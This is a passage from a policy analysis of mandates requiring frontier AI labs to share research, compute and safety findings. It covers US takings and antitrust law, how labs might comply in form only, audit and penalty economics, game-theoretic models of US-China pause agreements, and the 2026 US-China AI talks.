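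Courts also enforce limits on these conditions. Several blocked a 2021 order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, because it went beyond the president's power over purchasing. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company sued, arguing that he had not made a reasoned decision. A purchasing rule also needs a test that a lab can pass or fail. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and warned that the blueprint's audits and its gate for government purchases depend on methods that do not exist yet.

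### Trade secrets and compensation

Trade secrets count as property under the US Constitution, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the pesticide maker could claim compensation for test data it had given regulators under a promise of secrecy, but not for data the company submitted after the law had changed to permit their use and disclosure.

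A mandate covering findings that labs already hold would therefore be more open to legal challenge than one covering future findings. Congress could strengthen its position by making sharing a condition of a benefit, such as the release approval in the MONITOR Act. This might not be enough, because in 2015 the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit for which the government could demand something in return, and a lab would argue that selling access to an AI model is no different.

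Compute raises a similar problem. Courts are especially likely to find a taking when the government lets outsiders occupy or use someone's physical property, and ordering a company to run a competitor's work on its chips comes close to that. Compute sharing, which has the lowest leakage risk, could therefore be one of the easiest forms of sharing to challenge in court.

A successful takings claim would usually make the mandate more expensive without stopping it, because courts rarely block a taking if the owner can sue for payment. Congress could set up the payment in advance, as it did in the federal pesticide law. Under that law, a company that relies on a competitor's safety data must offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two companies cannot agree. The statute creating the mandate should also authorise the regulator to share its findings, since federal officials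 who disclose trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime.

### Antitrust law on cooperation

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output almost automatically. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts would probably uphold joint safety tests and the exchange of incident reports. Labs may still avoid both, because a long lawsuit is costly even for the winner.

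Agreements to slow down carry the most risk. Felstead goes through four versions of a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- A lab that pauses on its own, under public pressure, runs little risk, because it has agreed nothing with its competitors.
- Labs that sign a contract to pause run a considerable risk, because they have agreed to restrict output.
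- Labs that each promise a common auditor to pause when any of them fails a test might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.
- Labs that pause because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

The same reasoning applies to voluntary help between competitors. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to human-level AI first. Felstead notes that if OpenAI worked out the details with such a competitor, the deal could count as an illegal agreement. A sharing mandate would avoid this, but only for the sharing that the law requires. If engineers who meet to hand over a training method also compare prices or release dates, the mandate does not protect that part of the conversation.

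Existing law offers partial cover for cooperation that goes beyond the mandate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures. A venture that notifies the government also limits any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The act covers exchanges of research information and the running of joint facilities, so a pool of findings or a shared cluster could qualify. It excludes:

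- exchanges of information on costs, prices or sales that the venture does not reasonably need
- restrictions on how members market or distribute their products
- agreements to divide a market

The protection is also tied to making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may fall outside it. The exclusions do not cover an agreed pause, which Felstead would allow through a narrow, time-limited exception.

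Felstead also favours copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information on cyber threats. A sharing mandate could include a similar exemption for anything a lab hands over under it and for the help a recipient needs to use it. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker but weaker, because the agencies can withdraw it and it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

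### Complying in form only

A lab can obey the letter of a mandate and still keep its lead. Each method of doing so leaves some trace.

| What the lab does | Sign an auditor can look for | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases findings late | A method appears in internal training code long before the lab shares it | The deadline runs from first use in training, not from product release |
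| Shares stale or incomplete findings | Recipients who follow the recipe get a weaker model than the lab does | The lab must share what its current best model uses and help until recipients can reproduce the result |
| Moves work to a private or foreign unit | Staff, money or chips leave, yet the lab's models keep improving | The duty covers affiliates and every finding that the lab has a right to use |
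| Prices access out of reach | Recipients use little of their allowance, or pay more than the lab's own product teams | Price tied to cost, with the same speed and usage limits as the lab's own teams |

An auditor can measure incomplete sharing by comparing how much compute it takes to reach the same performance with the lab's own code and with the published recipe. If it takes 100 units with the lab's code and 150 with the recipe, the lab has withheld improvements that cut compute use by a third. This test requires an auditor who can run the lab's code, and it can miss ideas that help only at the largest scale. A lab could also hide a useful finding among thousands of trivial ones, so the rule should require it to rank findings by how much they improved its models.

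Ownership rules need careful wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) counts a developer's revenue and spending together with its affiliates', but its definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. A mandate should close that gap. The bill's duties for large developers apply only to groups with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a research company with billions from investors but no sales would be exempt. If a lab held a 20 percent stake in such a company and an exclusive right to its results, ownership tests might miss the link, so the rule should depend on who has the right to use a finding.

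Firms can use price disputes to delay sharing. The regulator could set an interim price at the cost of supply, keep access open while an arbitrator decides, and adjust the bill afterwards.

The auditors could be modelled on the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would have access to unredacted records at any time, could lose their licence if they failed to follow their approved plan, and would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Under a sharing mandate, though, an auditor would see secrets from every lab, and keeping copies would make them a prime target for foreign spies. Auditors should therefore inspect records on each lab's premises and take away only their conclusions.

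Employees will often know about a withheld finding before any auditor does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, points out that the bill let members of the public report incidents in confidence but left out protection for whistleblowers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had protected whistleblowers across the industry. A mandate that relies on insiders should restore that protection and cover reports of withheld findings as well as safety incidents.

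### What a regulator can meter

A data centre operator can log how many chips each customer used, of what type and for how long, and the regulator can compare the logs with electricity use and chip purchases.

Chip-hours alone can be a misleading measure of how much computing a recipient gets. Suppose the mandate gives a recipient 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At 35 percent of peak speed, the chips perform about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, just under 1 percent of the $10^{26}$ at which the July FRONTIER Act starts to apply. If frequent interruptions by the owner or a slow network reduce the chips to 20 percent of peak speed, the recipient gets 43 percent less work from the same hours. The contract should therefore specify the type of chip, the network speed and the number of interruptions allowed.

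Metering can also expose hidden research. If a lab has 100,000 chips running and its declared projects account for 85,000, the auditor knows to ask about the rest. But a log of chip-hours does not show whether a job served safety or capability research, and a valuable idea may come from experiments too small to notice in the log. Metering works best for large training runs, where a lab would eventually have to use a secret method.

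### Penalties, payment and the value of a secret

A secret head start is worth more when the other labs comply, because the cheating lab receives their findings while withholding its own, and its rivals have slowed down. In Gan's model, complete sharing stretches the takeoff to 69 months, while a lab working at its old racing pace needs 18. If it kept that pace secret, it would finish 51 months ahead, and the contest formula would give it a 96 percent chance of the prize instead of 33 percent. Its competitors would notice long before then, but even a much shorter lead would make cheating worthwhile. This incentive can also unravel a mandate, because a lab that suspects others of cheating is safest if it speeds up.

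Frequent audits limit the head start a lab can build. The table assumes that an audit always uncovers the secret and that the prize is worth $100 billion, and it uses Gan's value of 0.075 a month for decisiveness.

| Time between audits | Largest secret lead | Chance of winning | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 month | 35% | $1.7 billion |
| Three months | 3 months | 38.5% | $5.2 billion |
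| One year | 12 months | 55% | $22 billion |

The July FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Over three months, one violation would cost a lab at most about $90 million, while the lab would gain $5.2 billion. Even if auditors always caught the lab, the fine would have to be nearly 60 times as large to remove the profit. If they caught one case in four, it would have to be about 230 times as large. The assumed prize is plausible, since Basu cites reports that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

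Fines on that scale would be hard to collect and might punish honest mistakes. The regulator could instead remove the advantage by ordering the lab to share the finding and to stop using it in training for as long as the lab had kept it secret. The regulator would then not need to estimate what the lead was worth. Expelling a lab from the pool for cheating is a weaker threat, because a lab that is far ahead needs the pool least, and losing access to safety findings would make its models more dangerous.

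Payment makes honesty more attractive. Let $G$ be what a lab gains by hiding a finding, $P$ the payment for sharing it, $F$ the fine and $q$ the chance of being caught. If a lab that hides a finding forgoes the payment, sharing pays at least as well when

$$P \ge G - qF$$

With $G$ at $5.2 billion and $q$ at 25 percent, the fine must be at least $20.8 billion if sharing earns nothing, and at least $12.8 billion if it earns $2 billion.

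How the regulator sets $P$ affects the race. If recipients pay only the cost of copying, as under the Google order, labs will probably invent less and hide more. A state that wants a slower race may welcome less invention, but the mandate fails if labs hide their methods. A large bonus for whoever discovers a method first overcorrects by giving labs a new reason to race.

A middle course is to repay a lab's research costs plus a fixed margin, whether it made the discovery first or third. Labs may inflate their costs to collect more, which the regulator could limit by basing payment on what an efficient developer would spend to find the method. The American telephone rules used a similar cost standard, and the companies that had to share complained that it left them too little reason to invest. For safety findings, the state could use public money to pay more than cost, because extra safety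 research does not intensify the race.

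## Choosing between a national and a multilateral mandate

A national regulator can audit and fine only the labs that its own courts can reach. Several states could instead adopt a sharing duty together, either among allies only or with the main rival included.

| Scope | Effect on racing | Material that reaches the rival | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Can slow its own labs | A loss | Domestic law and auditors |
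| A group of allies | Can slow labs in every member state | A loss, with more places for it to leak from | Common rules on ownership, security and exports |
| A group with the main rival | Could also slow the interstate race | The purpose of the mandate | Inspectors inside the rival's labs and data centres |

### What allies add

An allied mandate would close some of the gaps in a national one. A lab could not escape it by moving research to a unit in another member state. American labs would also be less likely to face a European order to share findings that American law required them to keep at home. Some allies control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A group with common export rules could therefore limit a rival's compute more firmly than the United States could alone.

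More labs also make more independent attempts at a breakthrough. In the logistic model used above for the race between states, with decisiveness at 0.075 a month, adding two allied labs to three equal American labs that are a year ahead of them would be equivalent to extending the group's lead by about three months.

The leakage problem remains, though, and probably grows. In the earlier invented example, the yearly chance that a rival steals the best model rose from 5 to 32 percent when three labs held copies. If two allied labs, each with a 10 percent risk, received the weights too, that chance would reach 45 percent. Each member would also vet staff and prosecute spies under its own laws, so the group's secrets would be no safer than in its most careless member. The rival, still outside the group, would have as much reason to race as before.

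### What changes when the rival joins

If the rival joins a multilateral mandate, capability that reaches it no longer counts as leakage. In Gan's model, full publication among labs removes the contest between them. The same reasoning could apply to states, since a state that must share every advance immediately can't gain a lead by moving faster.

Under a multilateral mandate, two states with the same model would not be equally powerful if one had far more chips to run it on, so they could go on competing over compute. They also have no common government to punish cheating. A state could secretly train a better model and share a weaker one, as a lab could under a domestic mandate, but the other state's main remedy would be to start racing again.

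Gan analyses this problem for a mutual pause, a different agreement that depends on the same trust. The pause is modelled on Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Washington and Beijing would promise each other in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Both sides would declare their compute, let inspectors count their chips, train only in audited data centres, and make their research transparent. The transparency requirement comes close to a sharing duty.

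A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one. In Gan's scenario, where a full race carries an 80 percent risk of global catastrophe, a leader that pauses alone must restart after 12 months or fall behind, which leaves a 29 percent risk. If both countries pause and continue safety research, the risk is 27 percent after 12 months, 7 percent after 24 and 2.3 percent after 36. But if the other country remains a danger after the first finishes takeoff, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79 percent risk.

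### Gan's agreement game

In this illustrative example, each country values survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at another 4. If both pause or both advance, they split control equally. If only one advances and the other fails to respond, the country that advances gets full control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

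| What happens | Payoff to this country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret while the rival pauses | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

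Monitoring can change this. Let $m$ be its intensity, the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. Each country pays $27m$ for it. Let $w$ be the response window, the time a country has to answer a secret advance before it loses its position. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability $1 - e^{-mw}$. If they do, the other country resumes racing, which gives it 1.0 rather than the 0.6 it would get from waiting, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

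A country keeps to the agreement if pausing pays at least as much as this gamble:

$$2.5 \ge 1.0 + (3.2 - 1.0)\,e^{-mw}$$

Rearranging gives $m \ge \ln(2.2/1.5)/w$, or $0.383/w$. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But a country gains only $2.5 - 1.0 = 1.5$ from the agreement and will not spend more than that on monitoring, so $m$ cannot exceed $1.5/27$, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least $0.383/0.056$, or about 6.9 months. In general, cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

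With a 12-month window, light monitoring is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At the required level, $m = 0.032$, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would find it in time 32 percent of the time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that figure to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost a government 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

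Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. But inspectors who can find a hidden training run may also learn how the host trains its models. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because such transparency can threaten a state's security.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

The response window shrinks even if both countries keep their promises. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and moves faster. For a follower six months behind, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls below the 6.9-month minimum in month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterring a secret advance would exceed what either country gains from the agreement.

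| Cost of monitoring | Window needed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| As assumed | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Double | 13.8 months | Never |

The pause in this example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a side that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so halving the cost makes the agreement last almost to the end. Cooperation ends in month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart its programme or compute doubles every three months. An agreement that froze each side's stock of chips would prevent compute growth from ending cooperation in this model, but each side would then have to verify the other's chip purchases as well as its training runs.

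The dates depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race, the threat to restart is not credible at first because a race is too dangerous. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, each side gains less from the agreement, which lasts only until month 0.1. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so two countries that expect each other to race will race even when an agreement could hold.

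### Rivals that are more alike have less time

As shown earlier, a follower that does most of its own research catches up sooner than one that depends on the leader's ideas. In the next table, the lead is still six months, but the follower has more research capacity.

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
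|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

The Federal Reserve's estimate of China's compute, discussed above, implies that China's research speed is about 43 percent of America's, close to the third row. Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with such a follower could start, and by Gan's formula it would last about five months.

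If two countries have equally capable models, one that breaks an agreement by secretly advancing takes the lead immediately, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is worth little. If a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, cooperation can't start.

Any mandate that narrows the gap between the two sides could end their cooperation sooner. If a domestic mandate leaks enough to double the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, a rough calculation with Gan's equations, starting from the same gap, puts the end of cooperation at about month 11 instead of 19. If the rival instead steals weights that close half the gap, cooperation ends at about month 6. A state that may later want a pause with its rival therefore has another reason to prevent leaks now.

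Deliberate sharing narrows the gap between the rivals too, but it can make the agreement more valuable. Suppose access to shared research adds 0.3 to each country's payoff from cooperating. The window needed then falls from 6.9 to 3.0 months, which is short enough even for a follower with the leader's compute. But if a country that cheats also keeps the 0.3, the window needed is 4.9 months, and an agreement with that follower fails. The 0.3 is invented, but the comparison suggests that rivals should share things they can withdraw, such as hosted access or time on a joint cluster. A country that already has the other's model weights loses little when the other side stops sharing.

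### What sustains restraint

Fudenberg and Koh built their model of two competing firms to study restraint without a regulator, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, each player holds back because the other would respond to a breakout by racing too, so restraint does not depend on inspectors.

They find that restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research is faster and when the players are more patient. A simple case shows how the first two fit together. Suppose both players have advanced exactly as far as safety allows. If both race, their profits grow at a rate $\Delta$, but each faces a constant danger $\lambda$ of a disaster that ends everything. If both keep pace with safety, which advances at a fraction $g$ of full speed, profits grow at $g\Delta$ without danger. Pacing pays both of them at least as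 well when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)\Delta$$

With $\Delta$ at 4 percent a year and $g$ at 0.25, the danger has to reach 3 percent a year. If shared safety research raised $g$ to 0.75, a danger of 1 percent would be enough. Better safety research alone does not guarantee restraint, though, because the players may still race when the danger is in the middle range.

Restraint is also weaker when players can hide their capabilities. Two states could reduce this problem by exchanging test results on their unreleased models without sharing the models themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to imply the opposite, since states in their model cut safety when they learn that they are close. But those states choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's players watch each other and respond. Openness is therefore more likely to help if each state can detect a breakout early enough to respond.

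### Joint laboratories and international projects

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China merge two of their most successful labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best lab in the world, which they call OpenSeek. They want the merger to make sharing credible, because a promise to share a model is hard to trust even though sharing it costs almost nothing. As long as OpenSeek stayed at the frontier, both countries would know that they had the best AI available. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because it would mean giving up the civilian benefits of AI, from medicine to economic growth.

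The American and Chinese governments would channel their AI investments into a joint lab. The lab would produce one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power used to run finished models (inference compute) roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint lab to be more careful about safety, since neither country would fear falling behind.

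This deals with some of the mistrust, because researchers from both countries would work on the same model. It doesn't prevent either government from running a secret project outside the lab, and that project could start from the joint model. The situation would then resemble Gan's case of two equal countries, in which a secret project takes the lead immediately. The compute split also requires much more from one side. If inference chips are distributed like the high-end compute in the Federal Reserve's estimate, 74 percent American and 14 percent Chinese, an equal split would leave each country with 44 percent.

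Other proposals would build an international organisation, and they differ in whom they include:

- Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks to the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought argues that it fits AI better than the usual comparisons, because human-level AI would mainly have commercial uses.
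- Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest a safety project partly modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers the compute and access to advanced models that they need to study safety.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single institution to be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

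Intelsat shows how a leading state can share a technology without giving up control. The United States initially owned 61 percent, and later rules tied each member's investment and votes to its use of the system. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI project on this model would probably be limited to allies and would leave the race with China in place.

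CERN can include scientists from rival states more easily because its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Frontier AI has military uses, so CERN's approach suits AI safety research better than capability research.

### Sharing only safety research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the opportunity to do harm. It finds that the most suitable areas are shared protocols and verification, such as ways to check what a data centre is doing. Verification research would also make an agreement like Gan's last longer by lowering the cost of monitoring.

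Gan estimates that safety sharing would cut the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third if an agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the game, that reduction raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The benefit remains as long as inspecting the safety programme adds less than about 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

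Safety sharing could also help without an agreement, provided the leader slows down. The figures below cover the case where both countries complete takeoff.

| What the leader does | Follower has its usual safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% risk | 94% risk |
| Takes its longest safe pause, with safety research | 94% risk | 47% risk |
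| Spends 7.7% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 90% risk | 35% risk |

If the leading country races, it has little safety knowledge to pass on, and neither country has time to use it. This supports the earlier suggestion that a domestic mandate should make safety findings public, and implies that the mandate must also slow the labs. A state can publish its own safety findings without a treaty, even if its rival publishes nothing, but it can't make the rival use them.

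### Objections to a wider mandate

Even if a mandate includes the rival, others might still get the technology. Thieves in either country could steal a model that both governments and their contractors can copy, and terrorists or smaller hostile states could do harm with it even if neither superpower wanted them to. Hosted access from a few secure sites would reduce this risk, but it would also give the owners of those sites power over everyone who depended on them.

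A joint lab would concentrate power further. Goldstein and Salib stress that neither superpower could dominate the other, but the two governments together could dominate everyone else. Each government would also get a version of the model adapted to its own political values, which in China's case could make censorship and surveillance more effective. MAGIC would concentrate power even more, since nobody outside it could legally build a competitor.

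Free riding is more of a problem among many members than between two. If five allies would each gain 30 from a safety project that costs 100, the group would gain 150, but no ally would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the other four pay. Linking contributions to use, as Intelsat did, works for hosted access or compute, because members who don't pay can't use them, but not for published findings, which are free to everyone. In capability research, members might spend less on their own programmes and wait for the group's results. That would slow the race, but it could also leave the leading state paying most of the cost.

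The biggest obstacle to a multilateral mandate at present is that the leading country doesn't want to share. After talks with Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that China wanted to stop American progress, and added, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

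Whether this position makes sense depends on how dangerous a race is. Suppose the leader expects to win 86 percent of control in a race, the figure for a six-month lead when decisiveness is 0.3. With Gan's other numbers, racing is worth 1.9 to the leader if the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent and 3.2 if it is 10 percent. An equal split under a mutual pause is worth 2.5. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent will therefore refuse an equal split that it would accept at 40 percent. KSL notes that Trump has called fears of AI's threat to humanity a "hoax".

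Opinion in the United States is less settled than the president's. KSL reports that 55 percent of respondents to a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said it would be good to slow AI development. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing frontier AI.

### US-China talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments kept talking throughout the year, mainly about accidents and testing. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued in July that such talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

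*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both, but referred to AI rather than super intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which promised a further exchange no later than November.

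In mid-November, the governments were also planning to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This comes close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

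Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum safety guardrails, but no published text seems to define them. The clearest result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*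 (2026).

The disputes over chips continued. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who expected the latest chip curbs to test the improved relations. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

These talks do not involve sharing capabilities or compute. The incident channel would also do little to support a pause like the one in Gan's game, because each side would report its own accidents, and a state secretly training a model would have no reason to report the training.
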